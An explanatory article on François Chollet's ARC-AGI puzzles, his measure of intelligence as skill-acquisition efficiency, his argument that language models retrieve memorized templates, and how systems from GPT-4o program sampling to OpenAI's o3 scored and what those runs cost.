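# François Chollet's skepticism about fluid intelligence in language models, before and after the ARC-AGI scores of reasoning models

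## Fluid intelligence and the ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher who created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, in 2015 and worked at Google until November 2024. He co-founded ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, and after leaving Google he started the AI laboratory Ndea with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*.

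Chollet is also one of the best-known skeptics about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For years he argued that these models retrieve patterns they memorized in training and lack fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems unlike any they have seen before. He used ARC-AGI to test for this ability and published the first version in 2019. Language models did badly on that version until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored above 75%.

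Unlike most people who doubt that language models are intelligent, Chollet had committed in advance to a test that could prove him wrong. His reading of the scores therefore deserves attention, but also some scrutiny, since he designs the puzzles, sits on the board of the foundation that verifies the results, and co-founded a company that is betting on a different technique.

### Skill and intelligence

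In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) complained that AI researchers had been measuring the wrong thing. They would build a system that did well at one task, such as chess or Go, and treat the result as progress towards intelligence. But an observer can infer very little from a system's skill about how the system acquired it. A developer can write the necessary knowledge in by hand, or supply so much practice data that nearly every situation in the test resembles one from training. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill in these ways, but the skill may be worthless as soon as the task changes.

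Psychologists draw a related distinction between crystallized intelligence, a person's stock of knowledge and practised routines, and fluid intelligence, which a person needs when that stock is not enough. A locksmith relies mostly on crystallized intelligence to open a familiar lock, but needs fluid intelligence to open one of unknown design. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) survey work on Chollet's tests in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* and hold that most evaluations of AI still measure crystallized intelligence.

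Chollet's proposal was to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For a single task, his formula comes down to this:

intelligence = skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches. Priors are the information about the task that the system started with, experience is what it learned during training, and generalization difficulty is how far the test departs from what the training covered. The full version averages this ratio over the different courses of training that would get the system to the required level, weights each task by how much people value skill at it, and averages again over a scope, which is the range of tasks under consideration. So on this account, a system is intelligent only over some scope, not in general, and Chollet cares about roughly the scope that humans cover.

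Chollet defined priors, experience and generalization difficulty exactly, using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Suppose the shortest program that performs a task at the required level is 1,000 bits long. Priors are the fraction of those bits that the system starts with. Experience is the fraction it receives afterwards, counting only information that is both relevant and new to the system, so the thousandth repeat of the same example adds nothing. Generalization difficulty is the fraction still missing given the starting system and the shortest program that handles all the training situations perfectly. If that training program already works on the test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit for the task.

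Suppose two systems, A and B, both reach a skill of 0.8 on the same task. Both start with 100 of the 1,000 bits, so their priors are 0.1. Practice gives A another 100 bits and B another 400, so their experience is 0.1 and 0.4. Set the generalization difficulty at 0.5 for both. A then gets 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2, and B gets 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8. A leaderboard would show a tie, but by Chollet's measure A is two and a half times as intelligent on this task. The example slightly favors B, because more training usually leaves less of the test uncovered. If B's generalization difficulty fell to 0.25, its result would halve to 0.4.

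Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real system, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that produces an object. The formula is a guide for designing tests. A good test should keep the denominator small and similar for everyone who takes it, by requiring little prior knowledge and offering little chance to practise, so that differences in score reflect differences in learning. A percentage score on ARC-AGI directly measures only skill at ARC-AGI puzzles. It indicates intelligence to the extent that the test-takers did not already know the answers or similar ones.

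*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, contains a fair objection to Chollet's definition. The everyday notion of intelligence is broad and probably does not reduce to efficiency at acquiring skills, although such efficiency is surely one sign of it. An AI system that needed vast amounts of training and then solved problems no person could solve might do poorly on Chollet's ratio, but many people would still call it intelligent.

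Chollet's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) follows from the same idea. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third generation of the test, the ARC Prize Foundation reserves the term AGI for a system that can learn every skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. In *ARC-AGI Series*, the organisation explicitly rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. A company might automate most jobs by collecting data and training a separate model for each one, which would meet the economic definition but not Chollet's.

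### How a puzzle works

The first generation of the test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the input into the output. The solver then gets one more input and has to produce the output. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. There are no instructions, and the rule differs from puzzle to puzzle.

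ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a small example in which numbers stand for colours and 0 for the empty background. A slash separates the top row from the bottom row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

Each example input has a single coloured cell, and each output is filled with that colour. The natural rule is "fill the grid with the one colour present", so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8. Most people see this at once, but a lookup table built from the examples would not solve it, because it would map 1 to a grid of 1s, 4 to a grid of 4s and 6 to a grid of 6s, with no entry for 8. The coloured cell is also in the left column in all three examples, so the rule "fill the grid with the colour in the left column" fits them just as well, but it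 fails on the test, where that column is empty. The solver has to find the right abstraction from three examples that fit more than one rule.

An answer counts only if the size of the grid, the colours and their positions all match the solution, so a 2 by 2 grid with three correct cells scores zero. Random guessing almost never works, even if the solver knows the size of the grid, because ten colours allow 10,000 different 2 by 2 grids and 10 to the power of 100 different 10 by 10 grids. Chollet originally gave solvers three tries per test grid, but the usual number is now two.

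Real puzzles are harder than this one, though not much harder for people. In one that Vahdati and colleagues reproduce, the solver sees only two examples and then has to draw cyan diamond shapes symmetrically around each short red line segment. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, a person takes about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task.

Human performance on ARC-AGI is less settled than the slogan "easy for humans" suggests. A team at New York University gave forty randomly chosen tasks to online workers in 2021, and on average about 84% of the workers solved each task, according to *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. The tasks came from the easier training portion of the test, so the figure probably overstates human performance on the rest. Vahdati and colleagues cite a later study from the same university with an average of 77%, but also describe human accuracy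 as near-perfect. Both can be true in a sense, because a group of people will usually include someone who solves any given puzzle, while an average person misses a good number of them. Comparisons between a model and "human level" therefore depend a lot on whether the writer means a group or an average person.

### Core knowledge

The puzzles do assume some knowledge. Solving the red-line puzzle requires some idea of what a line or a reflection is. Chollet tried to restrict these assumptions to what developmental psychologists, above all Elizabeth Spelke, call core knowledge, meaning abilities that people have at birth or acquire very early without much teaching.

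Chollet listed four groups. The first is the understanding that objects hold together, persist over time and affect one another by contact. In one of his sample puzzles, a diagonal line rebounds off a red obstacle. The second is goals, since many puzzles are easiest to understand as a process with a purpose, such as one shape moving until it reaches another. The third is small numbers and counting. For example, a solver may need to find the shape that appears most often. The fourth is elementary geometry and topology, including symmetry, rotation and the difference between inside and outside.

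The ARC-AGI puzzles deliberately contain no language. ARC Prize points out that a puzzle in English would put anyone who does not read English at a disadvantage, along with any AI system that had not trained on a great deal of text. Chollet wanted to remove the advantage that systems gain from such training.

ARC, which people later treated as a measure of AGI, had serious weaknesses that Chollet acknowledged. He had not measured the puzzles' generalization difficulty, a term in the numerator of his formula for intelligence, or shown that scores predicted success at anything else. He thought that 1,000 tasks might be too few and too similar, that all-or-nothing marking was crude, and that he might not have captured core knowledge correctly.

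### Who gets to see the puzzles

A test of novelty only works if the puzzles are new to the solver, so ARC Prize controls access to them. In 2019 Chollet divided the 1,000 tasks into 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept secret. The current division, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, has two hidden sets of 100 tasks each.

Anyone can download the training set and the public evaluation set. The training tasks are mostly easier and introduce the format and the core knowledge behind it. Developers can check their progress on the public evaluation tasks, but a high score there proves little because the answers are on the internet.

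The private set is used for competitions. Entrants submit their program and the organisers run it offline, so nobody outside sees the puzzles. Commercial models can't be tested this way because they run on their owners' computers. The puzzles have to be sent to the company, which could in principle keep them. In mid-2024 ARC Prize therefore introduced the semi-private set, 100 unpublished tasks that it gives to commercial models through their interfaces. These tasks carry some risk of leaking, and most of the famous ARC-AGI results for commercial models come from this set.

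Even if the hidden puzzles never leak, developers can still prepare a model for them. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically, train on the successful reasoning and repeat the cycle, up to millions of puzzles. The model never sees the hidden tasks, but it has practised on puzzles very similar to many of them. In Chollet's formula, this practice raises both skill and the denominator, but the leaderboard shows only the rise in skill.

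### Language models, reasoning models and program search

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. Training adjusts the network's billions of numerical weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. From about 2019 to 2024, developers improved models mainly by using more data and computation in this first phase of training. After this phase, and before any further training in reasoning, the model is called a base model. It can take an ARC-AGI puzzle as rows of digits and write its answer in the same form.

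In 2022 researchers found that models do better on many problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. On the small puzzle above, the model might write that every input has one coloured cell, that every output repeats its colour, and that the test colour is 8. Each line becomes part of the input for what the model writes next, so a long chain lets the model do work that would not fit into a single step.

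A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought before answering. The model attempts many problems, and the training rewards chains that end in correct answers, making them more likely in future. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first well-known reasoning models.

Reasoning models shifted much of the computation from training to use. Test-time compute is the computation a system does to solve a problem it has been given. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or by making many separate attempts and choosing among them. Test-time adaptation is a broader term for any method by which a system changes its behaviour or its weights to fit the problem. One version, test-time training, briefly retrains the model on the example pairs of a single puzzle. Three pairs are far too few for that, so the developer's software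 creates variants of them, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping the colours.

Program synthesis is an older approach, and the one Chollet has long favoured. The system looks for a short program that reproduces all the examples, then runs it on the test grid. A developer first writes a small language of basic operations, such as "rotate", "find the largest object" or "fill with this colour". The system tries combinations of these operations and discards any that get an example pair wrong. For the 2 by 2 puzzle, "find the colour that is not background" followed by "fill the grid with it" would pass. The winning entry in the first ARC competition, in 2020, worked roughly like this and solved about 20% of the private tasks.

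Searching for the right program is hard because there are so many combinations of operations. With 100 basic operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs and 10 billion five-step programs. According to ARC Prize, Chollet's preferred remedy is to let a neural network suggest where to search, much as a person has a hunch about a puzzle's rule before checking it cell by cell. Ndea's plan to combine deep learning with program synthesis uses the same idea.

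## The argument that language models memorize, up to autumn 2024

Chollet had doubted language models for years, but he argued his case most fully in 2024. On 11 June he and Knoop launched ARC Prize, a contest with a prize pool of over a million dollars for a program that could beat ARC-AGI-1. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them for the launch in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* and spent much of the conversation trying to change Chollet's mind. Chollet made the case again in August at AGI-24, a conference in Seattle. In October, *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) gave the tidiest version of the argument. In it, Chollet explained why he thought language models would fail and what he would build instead.

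### Stored programs

Chollet pictures a language model as a database of small programs, each a function that turns one pattern of text into another, such as a routine for adding fractions. To predict text, the model has to learn a great many of these. With unlimited memory it could store a plain table of inputs and outputs, but its number of parameters is fixed, so it has to compress by building new programs out of pieces of old ones. In his view, models generalize only because of this compression.

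In Chollet's account, a prompt then works like a database query, retrieving one or more programs and applying them to the input. Patel tested this account with a question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the best models scored about 95%. In a class of 30, a fifth of the students are 12, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are some other age? The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11, and Patel thought that finding it took some reasoning. Chollet said that depended on what "reasoning" meant. A solver that already has a template for such problems only needs to put in the new numbers and run it. Building a template on the spot from smaller pieces is much harder, and Chollet held that language models had very little ability to do this.

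Chollet also used the database picture to explain scaling laws, the regular improvement in performance as developers add data and computation. A bigger database holds more templates, so it answers more exam questions. He expected this to continue and to make money. He told Patel he had been saying for years that scaling up deep learning would keep producing gains but would not lead to AGI. In his view, GPT-4 had more skills than earlier models but generalized no further. Knoop and Chollet compare skill to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and the ability to generalize to a road-building company, which can connect new ones.

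The last step in Chollet's argument is that the world keeps producing tasks that no database covers. A model trained on millions of tasks still covers practically none of the infinite space of possible tasks. Chollet said that a self-driving car that works in the Bay Area would fail in London, and that if life were predictable enough to memorize, evolution would have given people hard-wired behaviour, as it did many insects.

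The argument relies heavily on this step, which is weaker than it looks, because the number of possible tasks matters little if the tasks people care about are similar to ones in the training data. Patel pressed Chollet on whether memorization could then automate all remote work. Chollet granted that it could automate almost anything that doesn't change, potentially including many jobs. He made an exception for programming, which he thought was full of novelty, and predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years. His thesis therefore allowed for language models to be useful, and even to have large economic effects.

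### Retrieval as an explanation

Patel's best counterexample was Gemini 1.5, a model from Google, where Chollet then worked. Given a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 speakers, the model could translate into that language. Chollet assumed that the model had reused a suitable template from its enormous training data.

This reply is hard to test. Nobody can list the programs inside a model, so a defender of the thesis can attribute any success to a stored template and any failure to a missing one. Patel made roughly this complaint when he said that a child who can solve any algebra problem has learned algebra, but when a model does the same, Chollet says it has memorized algebra. Chollet answered that people also use memorized routines much of the time, such as when they add numbers, but that they can do something else when no routine fits.

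Chollet was less absolute in conversation than in his slogans. He agreed with Patel that pattern matching and reasoning lie on a spectrum and that language models cover the earliest part of it. In the October post, he wrote both that a language model "cannot adapt to the slightest amount of novelty" and that its compressed knowledge generalizes some distance beyond what it has seen. These can't both be literally true. The milder claim, that models generalize locally and fail further out, is much more plausible. But without a way to measure how far a task is from what a model has seen, a critic cannot tell in advance which tasks the model should fail.

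ARC-AGI was Chollet's substitute for such a measure. He said that the solution to any of the puzzles is an extremely simple Python program, and that models already have knowledge of counting and symmetry. If they could assemble even simple new programs, they should do well, so he concluded that they must fail because the puzzles are unfamiliar.

Another possible explanation is that models have trouble reading the grids. Patel pointed out that a person given the puzzle as a string of digits would struggle too. Chollet replied that small grids with ten symbols are easy to write out as text, and that a model fine-tuned on some of the puzzles handles small variations of those puzzles well. That is decent evidence that the format isn't the whole problem, but the format could still make new puzzles a good deal harder for a model than for a person who can look at them.

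### Ciphers, sisters and test scores

Outside ARC, Chollet's favourite example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, so that a shift of three turns CAT into FDW. He said that language models could decode shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at unusual ones such as nine, though someone who understands the cipher finds all shifts about equally easy. He also used a riddle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. According to Knoop and Chollet, models got this right for common values of N and M but failed on unfamiliar ones.

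At AGI-24 Chollet added that apparent progress on such weak spots often came from human annotators patching the failures. He considered these fixes superficial, brittle, and too laborious to scale. If he was right, a model's success on a well-known trick question is little evidence of how it will handle a variation.

The examples support the view that familiarity matters a great deal, but they don't establish Chollet's stronger hypothesis that performance depends purely on familiarity. A model would show the same pattern if it had learned a general but unreliable procedure for shifting letters and practice had made it more reliable at the common shifts. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to measure success rates across all 25 shifts and check whether the errors were near misses or nonsense.

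The ARC scores were better evidence because anyone could check the trend. GPT-3 scored zero on the public puzzles in 2020, and Chollet later wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that it took four years to get from there to 5% with GPT-4o. Over the same period, developers made their models vastly larger, and scores on most other tests rose sharply.

That summary slightly favors his thesis. The table combines verified results from ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* (June 2024) and *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (September 2024).

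| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writing thousands of programs (Greenblatt) | 42% | 43% |
| Brute-force program search from 2020, no language model | 39% | 17% |
| o1-preview | 21.2% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% |
| o1-mini | 12.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

GPT-3's 0% was on the public puzzles, while GPT-4o's 5% was on the semi-private set. GPT-4o scored 9% on the public puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also an ordinary language model, scored 14% on the semi-private set, so "0% to 14%" would have been just as fair a summary. These are still poor scores for puzzles that most people can do, and a 2020 program without a language model beat every ordinary model in the table on both sets.

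### The claim that OpenAI set back AGI

In the June interview, Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He blamed the company for ending the custom of publishing frontier research, and for setting off a wave of hype that drew nearly everyone into language models, which he called an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. In 2015 or 2016, he said, perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI, but progress was faster because they explored more directions.

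The technology site TechRadar featured the remark on 3 October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). Chollet made it on 11 June 2024, before OpenAI had released any reasoning model, so he wasn't commenting on the models of 2026.

Chollet offered no calculation for the figure, which is best read as an expression of his annoyance. His complaint about secrecy could be right whether or not language models lead to AGI, but his complaint about misdirected effort assumes that they don't, which was the point in dispute. The second complaint also fits poorly with what he told Patel later in the same conversation, that a high-scoring ARC system would probably need to use deep learning, and language models in particular, as the leading ARC entry already did at the time.

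### What would have changed Chollet's mind

When Patel asked what a future model would have to do, Chollet said he wanted a "critical mass of cases" in which a model met a task that was truly new relative to its training data and adapted to it on the fly. He said he would apply the same standard to any AI technique.

Chollet also told Patel that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year. When Patel asked whether such a score would mean that AI was on track for AGI, Chollet said "quite possibly, yes", provided that nobody had trained the model on material meant to anticipate the test. He would accept letting the model write and run code, as well as a modest amount of training on core knowledge, but he would consider it cheating to generate millions of similar puzzles and rely on some overlap with the hidden ones.

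Chollet deserves credit for saying all this beforehand, and the condition about training is sensible. But companies don't publish what they train on, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a high-scoring commercial model met the condition. This gave Chollet a reason to doubt almost any result, whether or not he intended it to.

Chollet also told Patel that a system that solved ARC from core knowledge alone would be a huge milestone but probably not AGI. The day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) wrote that beating ARC-AGI was "necessary, but not sufficient" for AGI. The same post corrected the launch material, which had presented the 85% target as the average human score on the evaluation puzzles. The published human scores actually came from the training puzzles.

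### Test-time training and the 2024 contest

The strongest ARC system in June 2024 was already a language model. Jack Cole, of the team MindsAI, had scored about 34% on the private set with a 240-million-parameter model, far smaller than commercial models. Cole trained it on millions of generated puzzles, then used test-time training on each test puzzle. Patel asked whether this showed that language models were on their way to human scores.

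Chollet replied that the result depended on test-time training and that the approach scored 1 or 2% without it. Unlike ordinary models, which don't change while people use them, Cole's model learned something new about each puzzle. Chollet described this as a form of program synthesis. A traditional search combines one or two hundred basic operations into long programs, while Cole's method draws on millions of building blocks inside the network and recombines them only shallowly. Chollet expected the best systems to fall somewhere between the two.

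The contest ran until November. Programs ran without internet access for up to 12 hours on a single older graphics chip, or about seven minutes for each of the 100 private puzzles. The best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5%, mostly because of test-time training and program search guided by neural networks. This was still far below the 85% needed for the grand prize. On the separate leaderboard for systems that could use commercial models, ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 53.6% for Jeremy Berman and 47.5% for a joint team from MIT and Cornell.

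Chollet had endorsed test-time training on the day the contest opened, so he did not invent the endorsement to explain away the later gains, though he already knew about Cole's 34%. The endorsement does not fully fit with two other things he said. Cole's method relied on millions of synthetic puzzles, which came close to what Chollet called cheating. And in October he wrote that the inability to handle novelty was an intrinsic limitation of all deep learning. Test-time training is deep learning, with the same kind of network and the same method of adjusting its weights, only applied later. Chollet avoids the contradiction by counting it as program synthesis. That is reasonable, but it stretches a term that usually means searching through explicit programs, and it lets him count a success for neural networks as a success for his side.

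### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

A more direct challenge came within a week. Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had heard about ARC through a colleague who knew Patel and thought that an ordinary language model could do much better than people believed. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes six days of work that cost around $40,000, mostly in OpenAI fees.

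Greenblatt had GPT-4o write Python programs to solve the puzzles instead of answering them directly. For each puzzle, he gave it the grids as images and as several kinds of text, along with handwritten examples of careful reasoning, and asked it about 5,000 times for a program that followed the hidden rule. His software ran every program on the example pairs and picked the 12 most promising. It then showed GPT-4o the output of those programs and asked for corrections, about 3,000 times in total. This is a refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against feedback and revises it. Finally, Greenblatt submitted the three most common answers from the programs that got all the examples right.

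The method solved 50% of a random sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles, give or take about 5 points. It solved 72% of training puzzles he had held back, compared with 85% for online workers. The corrections raised the score most. Without them, the method scored 37%, and he estimated that reaching 50% by sampling alone would have taken about 100,000 samples per puzzle from his best prompt.

His title wrongly claimed a new record. The earlier record of 34% came from the private set, and readers pointed out that the same system got over 50% on the public puzzles. Greenblatt agreed that he would not have made the claim had he known. But his method did no worse on unpublished puzzles when ARC Prize ran it, scoring 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private one. The 2020 search program, by contrast, lost more than half its score on unpublished puzzles. The public puzzles were probably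 in GPT-4o's training data, but the model could hardly have memorized unpublished ones.

Greenblatt argued that the result leaves Chollet with three claims that cannot all be true:

- A score of around 50% on the evaluation puzzles requires at least a little learning while solving them.
- Picking the best of a few thousand programs does not count as learning.
- Language models never learn anything while in use.

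He gave up the claim that models never learn while being used. Practically none of 6,000 random Python programs would come close to the rule of an ARC puzzle. GPT-4o's programs were close enough that a few thousand were sufficient, so the model must have learned something from the examples in its prompt. He thought that this learning was much weaker than a person's, and that some of the failures had little to do with reasoning. For example, GPT-4o could not reliably read the colours in an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12, which counts against Chollet's claim that unfamiliarity alone explained the low scores.

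In a reply that a reader quoted under Greenblatt's post, Chollet said that generating many programs and running them to see which ones work is program synthesis, with the language model guiding the search to the right area. He could fairly say he had held this view all along. He had given a talk on these ideas in Davos in March, and when Patel described an early version of the experiment in the June interview, Chollet called the use of a code interpreter legitimate.

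Greenblatt objected that if any model with a Python interpreter counts as a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic programs, the claim that hybrids are necessary has little content. He added that human engineers are also much worse at their jobs without a computer to run their code. Another reader answered that the claim still had content, since a language model that read the puzzles and wrote out the correct grids without running code would refute it.

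In *Community Newsletter 1*, ARC Prize reminded readers that only scores on the private set were official, and the contest rules kept commercial models away from that set. On 12 June, before the experiment came out, ARC Prize had justified its limits on computation by writing that without them a brute-force search could pass for intelligence. In October Knoop estimated that this method would need more than 100 million programs per puzzle to beat the test. Greenblatt's results give a similar order of magnitude. His best prompt scored 34% with 2,048 samples and gained about three points with each doubling, so reaching 85% would take 17 more doublings, or about 268 million samples, assuming that the trend held that far.

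Chollet had made efficiency part of his definition of intelligence in 2019, so his appeal to it was not an afterthought, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's main point. In June Chollet had said that models which could synthesize new programs, "however simple", should be able to do ARC. GPT-4o then wrote correct programs for more than 40% of a set of unpublished puzzles. It was wasteful and needed software to find the correct programs, but "fetching" doesn't describe what it did well. The experiment contradicts the claim that models can't handle any novelty, but not the milder version of Chollet's thesis.

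### o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In June, Patel had described the training behind such models quite accurately and said that friends in the field thought it would be fairly straightforward to add. Chollet replied that this was an empirical question, but that his intuition was that deliberate reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part".

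The new model was unimpressive on ARC. ARC Prize found that it solved 18% of the 100 puzzles in the semi-private set, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, compared with Claude's 0.3. The full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December, reached about 32%.

ARC Prize described o1 as a move from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning". OpenAI had trained o1 on many synthetic chains of thought, so the model had a stock of reasoning templates as well as facts. The organisers predicted that such models would do well on problems that fit a known template but would still struggle with problems that required new reasoning. Chollet had already told Patel in June that a solver could pass even reasoning benchmarks by memorizing a finite set of reasoning patterns.

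ARC Prize also conceded in the post that generating intermediate steps lets a model combine the programs it has learned and so adapt better to novelty, much as test-time training does. Knoop went further in October and called o1 the biggest genuine improvement in generalization in a commercial model since GPT-2 in 2019. Chollet's position already allowed for this kind of exception. In a remark that the forum post *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* reproduces, he said that language models can't adapt to novelty, at least until someone adds active inference (his term for learning during use) or puts them in a search loop. In June the exception had covered methods that retrained the model or checked its programs with outside software. By September it also covered a model that only wrote itself a chain of thought, and it had become hard to distinguish a language model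 from the hybrid that Chollet wanted.

The organisers also pointed out that o1's accuracy on maths problems rose in a straight line as computation grew exponentially, as Greenblatt's had, and that brute-force searches produce the same curve. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because very different processes can produce curves of the same shape.

### Chollet's alternative

By October Chollet was putting more effort into describing what should replace pure language models. Knoop and Chollet distinguished two kinds of abstraction. The first compares things by how similar they are, as a person does when recognizing a face, and neural networks are excellent at it. The second compares the exact structure of things, as a programmer does when noticing that two pieces of code do the same job. Chollet thought neural networks were poorly suited to the second kind, and gave their trouble with adding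 numbers reliably as an example. He believed all thinking mixes the two. A chess player, for example, calculates a few lines of play step by step but relies on intuition to choose them.

For ARC he suggested using a neural network to draw a kind of map. Finding a route through the Paris metro by trying every combination of lines is slow, but with a map a traveller can see roughly which direction to go. A network could place every possible grid on such a map, so that the grids between a puzzle's input and output would suggest the steps from one to the other. Or it could map the space of programs to show where to search first.

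Greenblatt's system was arguably a crude version of the second map, with GPT-4o supplying the guesses. Chollet did not treat it as a reason to expect much from larger language models. He wrote that scaling the current approach could not produce a machine that builds its own models of new situations, and that even with such a machine, AGI would still be a very long way off. But he expected someone to solve ARC-AGI within a few years by combining deep learning with program search.

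Eight weeks before OpenAI announced its o3 results, Knoop told the contestants that the solution would come from an outsider, not from a "commercial lab training massive models". He said he believed a model with 7 billion parameters and under 10,000 lines of code could do it.

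## The o3 scores of December 2024 and what Chollet conceded

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1. ARC Prize had tested the model beforehand and presented its scores at the event with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. o3 solved 75.7% of the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use far more computation. o1 had solved about 32%. In June Chollet had been "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year. o3 passed that mark six months later, and he called the result a breakthrough on the day it was announced.

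### Six attempts or 1,024

At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 at two settings. The model attempted each puzzle six times in the smaller setting and 1,024 times in the larger one, which used about 172 times as much computation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, understood the attempts to be independent, with the most common answer used as the model's final one.

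The table gives the results, with the costs ARC Prize now lists. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| Puzzles | Attempts at each | Score | Tokens in total | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $167 (outdated price) |
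| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

On the semi-private set, an attempt averaged about 56,000 tokens at both settings. The larger setting therefore used more attempts rather than longer ones, and the extra attempts removed about half of the errors. On the public set, the larger run used only about 86 times as many tokens as the smaller one, which doesn't fit the stated ratio. ARC Prize doesn't explain the discrepancy.

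Luck can't explain the jump from 32% to 75.7%, though Mitchell complained that the 100 semi-private puzzles are too few for strong conclusions. With that many puzzles, chance could move a score of 75.7% by about 8 points either way. o3 also doesn't seem to have simply memorized the public answers, which had been online for years. It scored only 4 to 7 points higher on the public puzzles than on the unpublished ones, whereas the 2020 search program's score had fallen by more than half on unpublished puzzles.

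### What the runs cost

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of a similar model. It later changed the comparison model twice. In a blog post on the day the results came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted a cost of $6,677 for the smaller run on the public puzzles, which is $60 per million tokens. At that rate, each semi-private puzzle cost about $20 at the smaller setting and $3,400 at the larger one.

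In March 2025 ARC Prize switched its estimates to the price of o1-pro, then the most expensive model in the industry. According to Dataconomy, Knoop thought this was closer to the true cost because of the amount of test-time compute involved. The estimates rose tenfold, to about $200 and $30,000 per puzzle. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported that the 87.5% result also disappeared from ARC Prize's leaderboard chart, which left out systems that cost too much to run. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, and most of the figures in the table are based on that price. It did not update the $167, which would be about $22 at the new price.

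So the best current cost estimates are close to the original ones. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, so o3 cost about five times as much as a person at the smaller setting and about 900 times as much at the larger one.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) calculated that at the larger setting o3 wrote about 137 pages per attempt and a total of 43 million words per puzzle, nearly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Ord's ten-year-old child could solve such puzzles in about four minutes. Ord also argued that o3 was barely better than o1 after accounting for cost. That argument relied on the March prices and became much weaker when ARC Prize lowered them again, though the change did not affect his word count.

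Chollet's formula for intelligence doesn't penalize this writing, because it counts information but not computation. But Mitchell pointed out that Chollet had also suggested that an intelligent system should use little computation on a new task, and she thought o3 violated this assumption. She first called the larger run "brute-force compute", then withdrew the phrase because a trained model generates the attempts instead of blindly trying every possibility.

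### The easy puzzles o3 failed

Even with 1,024 attempts at each, o3 failed 34 of the 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize considered those 34 straightforward for people and published o3's answers so that others could look for a pattern. Willison described solving one by drawing a line between the single blue squares and turning every rectangle that the line crossed blue.

The AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar went through o3's failures and found that it often seemed to have trouble with the format. He explains in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (2024) that a model reads a grid as one long string, row by row, so digits that belong to the same object can be 60 tokens apart. In several cases, o3 clearly had the right idea but skipped a row or drew a grid of the wrong size, which scores zero.

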